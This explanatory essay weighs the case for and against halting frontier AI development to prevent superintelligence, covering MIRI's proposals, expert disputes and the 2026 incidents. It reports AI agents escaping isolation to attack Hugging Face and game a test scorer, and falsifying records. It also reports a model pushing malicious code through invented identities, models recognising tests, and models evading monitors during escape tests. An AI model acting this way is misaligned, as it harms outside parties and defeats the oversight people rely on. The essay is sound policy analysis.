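# Halting Advanced AI Development to Prevent Superintelligence: The Case For and Against

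## What a halt to advanced AI would mean, and who is asking for it

A halt to advanced AI is a proposed international policy under which governments would stop companies and states from building general-purpose AI systems more capable than those that already exist. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters expect that a superintelligence would pursue its own aims, that people could no longer stop or correct it, and that human extinction would probably follow. The policy's foremost advocate is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Many people who share these concerns oppose a halt and would rather reduce the risk step by step while development continues,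 through technical research, testing, company commitments and regulation.

### How companies build frontier models

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model contains a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights and have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. In a second phase, developers reward answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Much of a model's behavior comes from this phase, including how it follows instructions, which requests it refuses and how it works through long tasks.

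An engineer therefore can't fix a model's unwanted behavior by correcting a line of code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that a modern system has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. They acknowledge that researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but hold that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or humanity intend, has to be done by training the model further and then testing whether the training worked. Most of the case for a halt depends on whether that method would still work for a system cleverer than the people testing it.

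Training needs computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the year's main international scientific assessment. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so about 30,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that rate would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

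Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per use than training it. The same kind of rule gives two operations per weight for each fragment, so the trillion-weight model could write about 45 billion answers of a thousand fragments each before using as much compute as its training did. A government could therefore forbid new training and let existing models keep running. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a widespread shift towards inference-time scaling, in which developers improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each problem. A ban on training alone would still allow developers to do this.

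Algorithmic progress would also weaken a limit on compute. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on FLOP permits increasingly capable models over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs. They also want the halt to begin before AI systems can automate AI research, because systems that design their own more capable successors (recursive self-improvement) might advance faster than any government could respond. Developers already routinely automate parts of this work, using AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

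### Pause, halt, off switch and pacing

Much of the public argument uses the word "pause" for all of these demands. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dropping the word because it leads people to think that modest slowing requires a global agreement and that a lasting moratorium would follow naturally from slowing.

| Demand | What it would stop | What it would leave running | Who would have to act |
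|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of more powerful models, for months or a few years | Existing models, safety research, smaller training runs | One company, one country or many |
| Halt | All advances in general capabilities, for years or decades | Existing AI and narrow AI | Nearly every state, with the United States and China first |
| Off switch | Nothing, until governments decide to use it | Everything until then, with closer monitoring of chips | Governments, with the cooperation of developers |
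| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities improve more slowly | Frontier development and all current uses | Single companies, or a government through regulation |

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. They said explicitly that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

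A halt has no set end date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, calls for a worldwide moratorium until there are robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe, and says that the field cannot yet list all of those problems. The halt would cover every stage at which danger might arise, including both the training and deployment of dangerous systems. The treaty draft that followed explicitly says that people would keep the AI applications they now have. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and a footnote in its *2024 Communications Strategy* says it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems.

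Barnett and Scher also use "short-term pause" for one stage of a halt. In their plan, governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer. They then impose a pause of months to years using whatever controls are available, and use that time to set up a moratorium lasting years or longer. So a person who calls for a "pause" may want six months of safety work or the first stage of a much longer halt.

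The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher make it their main request because they see too little political will for the halt itself. They stress that building the switch does not commit anyone to use it or to accept MIRI's view of the danger, but they also say openly that they want it because they want an eventual halt. A government could reasonably build the switch for other reasons, such as concern about terrorism, but it would still gain the means to carry out the halt that Barnett and Scher favour.

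Pacing is the newest of the demands and comes from inside the industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. On 30 November he disclosed in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay on its own is a pause by one company, but it serves a policy of continued development, and smaller-scale research went on.

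A moratorium and a slowdown differ as much in their practical requirements as in their aims. *Deconfusing Pauses* notes that a moratorium needs an international agreement, strict enforcement (possibly backed by the threat of force) and an institution that can adapt as the technology changes. A slowdown can come from ordinary safety regulation, rising costs or one country's limit on compute, and each of these helps a little even if the others fail. A decisive objection to a moratorium may therefore not apply to a slowdown. Similarly, evidence that a company can manage a six-week delay is almost no help in judging whether rival states could maintain a moratorium for twenty years.

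### From a fringe idea to a public demand

For a long time, few of the people most worried about AI wanted to stop it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalled that her circle in AI safety had mostly dismissed the idea. She had heard that slowing down would hold back the most careful developers and give the lead to reckless ones, that worldwide coordination was hopeless, and that campaigning would damage relations with friendly researchers in the laboratories. She replied that the same people willingly took on technical alignment, an extremely difficult problem, and had never shown that coordination was harder. She also pointed to valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear energy.

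Within three months the idea was in the newspapers. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause, which collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories would not stop voluntarily, but the laboratories did not stop and no government imposed one. That same month Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went much further in *Time*, calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement.

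The statement that followed in May drew more eminent signatories by asking for less. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum announcement from the same day, recorded that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Because the sentence proposes no policy, a signature is good evidence that someone takes the danger seriously but no evidence that they want a halt. Amodei, for example, signed it but opposes a halt.

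MIRI changed course in the same year. Its founders had set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that their latest research programme had largely failed. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would now probably rank above research, because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it expected. MIRI gave supporters much the same message in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

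Bourgon thought the new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to succeed, but that every alternative he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed in a note to the same document, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research, including technical work that regulators could use. MIRI kept to the plan, and by May 2024 it had stated its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

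In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The Bloomberg Law report *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, the American right-wing strategist, as a signatory, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates. The institute's website has since listed 134,015 signatories.

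The Statement sets two conditions for lifting a ban, which is more than earlier statements offered, but it does not specify who would judge that scientists agree, how anyone would measure buy-in, or how governments would enforce the prohibition. It also forbids only an end product, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and does not address the steps that lead there. MIRI's draft treaty would go much further and stop all work that advances general capabilities because, MIRI argues in its summary, nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Someone could sign the Statement and still think that stopping so early is a mistake.

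### Advocates, sceptics and people in between

Besides MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, two groups do much of the public campaigning. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives ControlAI's mission as averting the extinction risks of superintelligence. The group has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also drafted the bill against superintelligence that was introduced in the British Parliament, an event Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in May 2023, organises protests and lobbying. According to Longterm Wiki, it wants an indefinite international stop to frontier development, so it is campaigning for a halt despite its name.

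The most prominent sceptics of a halt work in AI laboratories. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so how they build AI matters as much as whether they build it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would develop advanced systems first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe development was possible. His argument needs careful checking because he runs a company that sells the technology, though that interest does not refute it.

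Independent technical researchers tend to focus instead on how a halt would affect alignment research. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment work and capabilities work are almost inseparable, so stopping one would hold back the other. She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Her argument seems weaker against a halt now than against a pause in 2023, because researchers now have far more capable models to study. It still has some force if the problems that matter appear only in systems nobody has built yet.

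The philosophers and grant-makers around effective altruism, a movement that has funded a good deal of AI safety research, often worry about how long a halt would last. A reader of *Deconfusing Pauses* objected that a permanent moratorium would require either an end to scientific progress or constant surveillance of all people and computers, and that either would forfeit most of humanity's future. The same reader thought a moratorium of years or even decades could be very valuable, provided somebody eventually lifted it. This is close to MIRI's stated position, but the two differ in how confident they are that a halt with no fixed end would ever be lifted.

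Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, is somewhere between the camps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about time. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

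## How to assess the claim that superintelligence would be fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they mean this as the expected outcome rather than the worst case. Many researchers who take the danger seriously think the prediction is much too confident. Some would still support drastic action because a far smaller risk might justify it.

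### The argument in five premises

In this argument, a "goal" just means an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, even when circumstances change. The argument does not require an AI system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

1. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. Developers reward outputs, and many different sets of internal drives would produce the same outputs during training. MIRI often compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. The premise would be false if systems that behave well in training generally have the motives their behavior suggests, or if they never develop lasting goals at all.

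2. Developers can't reliably set these goals or check what they are. Scher and colleagues point out that companies haven't solved easier problems: users can still get models to produce output that developers have tried to block, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. To refute this premise, researchers would need a way to read a model's goals from its weights, or a training method whose results held up in situations nobody had tested.

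3. Greater capability makes such goals dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable enough system would have a reason to take control from people whatever it was aiming at. Scher and colleagues think extinction could follow deliberately, because humans might otherwise build a competing AI, or as a side effect of goals in which human survival plays no part. This fails if the system's goals include enough regard for people, if it is too cautious to gamble on a takeover, or if other AI systems and human institutions can keep it in check.

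4. The first serious failure may be unrecoverable. Developers can study the failures of a system too weak to take over, but nobody gets to study a successful takeover and try again. The methods must therefore work the first time they face a system that could succeed. The premise loses most of its force if strong systems fail in much the same ways as weak ones, because developers could then fix the problems early.

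5. Researchers are not on course to solve alignment in time. This premise is about people and companies as much as about technology. It would be false if research sped up enormously, perhaps with help from AI, or if superintelligence turned out to be much further off than it looks. Scher and colleagues don't try to prove it in full. They argue only that success is far from guaranteed, which they consider enough to support their treaty.

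The strong conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of disaster by this route at about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). An estimate of 95 per cent requires about 99 per cent confidence in each premise, but 63 per cent confidence in each still gives about 10 per cent. The calculation can mislead, because people tend to underrate how far the premises support one another and to forget other routes to the same disaster. It does show that a moderate estimate requires far less confidence in the premises than the book's estimate does.

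### Why a 10 per cent risk might be enough

Scher and colleagues accept that many experts put the risk closer to 10 per cent than 100, but argue that even 10 per cent is unacceptable. Governments routinely impose strict controls on dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. For example, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the annual chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. A 10 per cent chance of losing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

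The comparison is weaker as an argument for a halt. A regulator who refuses a licence for a reactor can be confident that nobody will build it, but a government that stops its own AI companies can't be confident that others will stop. It therefore has to compare the risk under a halt as it would work in practice with the risk under the best alternative. Suppose a halt that some developers evaded would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 8, and strict regulation would cut it to 5. The original 10 per cent would then be an argument for regulation. These numbers are invented, and no one has reliable estimates.

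Supporters of AI development at its present pace may dispute the book's near-certainty that superintelligence would be fatal. But if they accept a risk of anything like 10 per cent, they still have to explain why AI should be allowed a level of risk that no other industry is, or show that every way of slowing down would make matters worse.

### What surveys and stated probabilities measure

The best-known survey comes from Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, who surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in the autumn of 2023. In one question, respondents were to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and then estimate how likely various long-run outcomes were. As Scher and colleagues report, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". With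 other wordings, that share was as high as 51 per cent. But the median answer was only about 5 per cent. About 15 per cent of the people invited took part.

Individual estimates vary more widely, partly because people are estimating different things.

| Who | When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | By 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
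| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 2025 | Existential risk from AI, loosely defined | 1–10% |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | 2025 | AI takeover | About 35% |

A civilisational catastrophe could come from a war or an engineered pandemic in which AI systems did exactly what people told them to. An AI takeover might leave some humans alive. These are different outcomes, so averaging the column would produce a number with no clear meaning.

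These figures are good evidence that serious worry is common among the people who build and study AI, but poor evidence of how large the risk is, because no expert has a record of predicting such events and nobody can derive the number from past cases. The 2023 answers also predate three years of rapid progress and all the incidents of 2026. Each estimate also includes a guess about how society will react. A researcher who expects governments to intervene will give a lower number than an equally worried colleague who doesn't, so citing the lower number as a reason for governments to stay out would be circular.

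### The exchange between MacAskill and Bensinger

MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, considers AI takeover an enormously important risk, but he was disappointed by the book and posted a critical review on X. He argued that the comparison with evolution proves little, because developers have tools that evolution lacked and can test a model in a wide range of environments. He described today's models as imperfectly aligned rather than catastrophically misaligned, and thought such a system could still be safe. For example, a risk-averse AI might accept a deal with humans instead of gambling on a takeover. His main complaint was that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of systems to help align the next. He thought a global ban was extremely unlikely, might backfire by letting laggards catch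 up, and drew attention away from more concrete work.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI granted that engineers have better tools than evolution, but thought those tools very unlikely to be enough if companies race. In his view, a model that behaves well enough to keep its customers hasn't passed any test relevant to superintelligence, because a superintelligence will keep discovering options that its developers never imagined, let alone trained for. He also doubted that an AI's caution would protect anyone, since a sufficiently capable system might find it riskier to leave humans in charge, where they could build a less cautious rival.

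Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Bensinger thought MacAskill was telling governments not to intervene in the AI race. MacAskill replied that he favours government monitoring of compute and measures to slow the period when AI accelerates its own development. He wants to pursue many policies that each help a little. Bensinger apologised for any misreading, but still thought the review was easy to read that way.

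The remaining disagreement was about confidence. MIRI holds that current alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be sure enough that all alignment work would be insufficient to conclude that only a global moratorium could make a real difference. He included work done with the help of advanced AI and in extra time gained through other safeguards. Bensinger's arguments give good reasons to think that the work could fall short, but they don't show that it would fall short almost every time, as the book's argument requires.

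Bensinger made a better argument for a weaker claim, that the chance of ruin is at least one in ten. He noted that MacAskill's optimism also needs several disputed premises to all be true, such as smooth progress and successful testing, and that it seems hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all of them. MacAskill replied, correctly, that he was criticising the book's argument, and the book doesn't argue for 10 per cent. But that doesn't give a reader deciding on policy a reason to dismiss the figure. MacAskill's stronger reply is that many partial measures would reduce such a risk more dependably than a campaign for a ban that he expects to fail.

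### Whether developers can learn from weaker systems

Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, has made the case for gradual learning more precise by distinguishing the capability level at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which such a plot could succeed. He sees no strong reason for these to be close together. If plotting starts well before it could succeed, researchers can catch weak systems plotting and test remedies on them. If it starts much later, people will already have had AI systems that are more capable than themselves and not hostile, and can use them to help solve the problem. Researchers lose the chance to learn only if the two levels nearly coincide, or if progress is so fast that developers pass both within months.

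Yudkowsky replied that slow progress doesn't remove the final step from systems that can't kill their makers to systems that can. He gave a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the two situations. Researchers see early signs of twelve and imagine and test for six more, which leaves six they didn't foresee. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail because of those six, he said, everyone is dead.

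The last part follows only if every solution is essential. Engineers usually try to arrange safeguards so that any one of them can prevent a disaster, and with several independent safeguards a two-thirds survival rate would be excellent. But the safeguards on AI may not be independent, because AI companies use similar training methods, and a flaw in those methods could defeat several safeguards at once. Yudkowsky's numbers are made up, and the more important question is how similar the two situations will be.

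Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers could then learn little from good results about what the system would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. Shlegeris agrees that this is the frightening case. He wants to avoid it by establishing, while systems are still fairly weak, that they aren't acting as adversaries.

Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would use the extra time well. He pointed out that models were already cheating on programming tasks in 2025 and that nobody had stopped development to fix it. Shlegeris also expects companies to be reckless, but he claimed only that gradual progress would make learning possible. A reader could therefore accept his technical argument and still want governments to force the companies to learn.

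### Amodei's claim that careful developers can make the risk small

Amodei makes a stronger claim than Shlegeris. He holds that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and he also wrote in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero.

He had explained his doubts about MIRI's reasoning in an essay early in the year. He thinks pessimists mistake a tidy argument about incentives for proof, and that people who work on AI systems every day learn how often such arguments fail. The models he sees don't pursue a single narrow goal. They draw on many humanlike characters in their training text, and developers can select and strengthen a good one. He accepts a more modest version of the danger, in which training is unpredictable, some of the strange behavior it produces will be persistent and destructive, and the problem becomes more serious as models become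 more capable.

MIRI disputes the point about narrow goals. Yudkowsky has long argued that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred goals has the same use for resources and control as one with a single goal. This is a fair reply to part of Amodei's argument, but it doesn't settle whether training can produce a system that sincerely cares about people, in which case some of its goals would protect them.

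Scher and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. They write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, even a careful developer can't yet know what the "right choices" are. Amodei himself has reported that one of Anthropic's models recognised some of its safety tests, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it mistook a test for real use. His claim may still turn out to be true, but it depends on inspection methods that don't yet work well enough, and on every leading developer using them. He says he worries most about the least responsible companies, and his own estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is much higher than "very small".

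### The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

Until July 2026, both sides had to argue mostly from laboratory experiments. That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible as specified.

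OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some of them found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

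The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks. Stealing the answers was a lesser motive. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and together the agents reached milestones that the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small trial, and where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

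This is strong evidence for the first two premises. OpenAI had told the agents what not to do, the agents understood, and hundreds of them did it anyway. It is weaker evidence for the third, because the agents were trying to get a better test result, and nothing in the findings indicates that they sought power for its own sake or had plans beyond the evaluation. MIRI would answer that its theory predicts this behavior in systems at this level, since more capable systems with equally minor goals would have more use for power. That may be right, but the incident can't confirm it.

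The study also has limits that affect how far its findings should be generalised. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyber misuse turned off. The investigators had six days on site, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to analyse most of it. They noticed no deception in its analysis but said they couldn't rule it out.

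Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, later gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. David Rein of METR was somewhat more reassuring about the present, observing in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do and that the year's incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

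The earlier history fits poorly with the claim that developers learn from small failures. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. This was the warning sign that Shlegeris's argument requires, and it appeared about two months before the attack. Whatever OpenAI's staff knew about it at the time, it didn't prevent the July attack.

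### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

In the same month, AISI ran a routine comparison of two simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was standard in its cyber tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 (about 21 per cent). The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

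In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on attentive people rather than on any technical barrier.

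AISI considered innocent explanations. A mistake in some of the prompts led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but in other runs it had everything it needed and still broke the limits. The agent might also have thought that its victims were part of the simulation, so AISI's researchers tested this by recreating the situation in simulated form. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

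The model seems to have used whatever justification let it continue the task. A simple mistake about what was real doesn't explain what it did. AISI (2026) noted that this behavior matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being tested. If training improved, developers found a serious fault and reduced it within months, as Amodei says they can. If the models only became better at recognizing tests, the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory, and this would be the first good example supporting Yudkowsky's worry about the final step.

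### Found and corrected, or only contained

The reassuring account of 2026 is that all these failures were survivable and people responded sensibly. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, the incidents shared a lack of monitoring, which is an ordinary failure of security practice that organisations know how to fix.

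AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases it had missed. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in tests by the same partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

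Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately covered a wide range of material, and most of the transcripts may have offered no comparable opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's first, narrower search also missed one of the four. Still, the wider search found nothing worse, which is evidence against the idea that serious misbehavior is widespread and unnoticed.

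AISI's repairs, though, were all forms of containment. They limit what a misbehaving agent can reach and make it easier to catch, but they don't change what it would do given the opportunity. That may be good enough for present systems, and it is an achievement of the incremental approach. But MIRI's argument concerns systems that could defeat their containment, so it matters more whether containment is keeping up as models improve.

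Earlier in 2026, AISI had judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well but relied on features of current models that might not last, such as reasoning in readable text. By December, it wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved", and that this made oversight more important just as several of the properties it depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

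The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. In another test, the researchers told models to try to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

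The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps. The models were also following instructions, so the test measured ability rather than inclination. July's agents had shown an inclination to break rules, but they left plenty of evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If the trend continues, investigators of a later incident will have less evidence than Wijk and colleagues had.

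## Building an off switch before deciding whether to use it

A government that finds the evidence of 2026 worrying but inconclusive might want the ability to stop AI development later without committing to it now. Barnett and Scher designed their main request, an off switch, for governments in that position. It would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary.

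### Why build it early

MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's paper estimates that the infrastructure could take years to build. If a government started only after deciding to halt, AI would keep advancing during those years. Delay would also make the job harder. Few companies can make advanced AI chips today, which helps governments control the supply, but MIRI expects this to be much less useful once the supply chain expands. Other countries may learn to make their own chips, and some chips may end up in military sites closed to foreign inspectors. Better algorithms would let developers do dangerous work with fewer chips, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

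There may not be much time to build an off switch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. If he is right, a switch that takes three years to build would probably come too late even if work began today. Clark has a commercial interest in making AI progress sound dramatic, but the argument for starting early holds even if there is only a fair chance that he is right.

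People who disagree about whether to halt AI development can still agree to build an off switch. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that the world will one day need to stop, and that being able to stop would then be worth *V*. Building the switch costs *C*, and the expected harm from its misuse is *H*. The switch is worth building if *pV* is greater than *C* + *H*. Someone at MIRI might put *p* at 90 per cent, but even a sceptic who puts it at 5 per cent should want the switch if *V* is more than 20 times *C* + *H*, which is plausible if the alternative is losing control of AI.

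MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. That's too strong, because people also disagree about *H* and *V*. Someone who expects governments to halt AI needlessly, or to use the monitoring against their own citizens, will think *H* is large. Someone who expects rivals to cheat will think *V* is small. Barnett and Scher accept that a switch could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that shared control and equal obligations under a treaty would reduce the risk. They think the danger is much greater if one country wins a race to superintelligence and then imposes a halt on everyone else. This is a good reason to prefer a switch negotiated early to one imposed late, but it won't satisfy a critic who thinks the world needs neither.

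### What the switch consists of

The name suggests a single button, but Barnett and Scher describe a collection of powers, institutions and equipment:

- A way to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are doing, which is the subject of the next section.
- Legal authority to stop a training run or withdraw a model, with a clear chain of command.
- An international body to oversee the system, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.
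- Tests and forecasts that tell officials when to act, and agreement on how many false alarms they will tolerate.
- Inspectors to follow up suspicious signs, and an agreed response to violations.
- Emergency plans for an AI system that has escaped its developer, including more than one independent way to shut down a data centre.
- Protection for the switch itself against hackers, officials attempting a power grab, and a misaligned AI that might use it to turn off its competitors.

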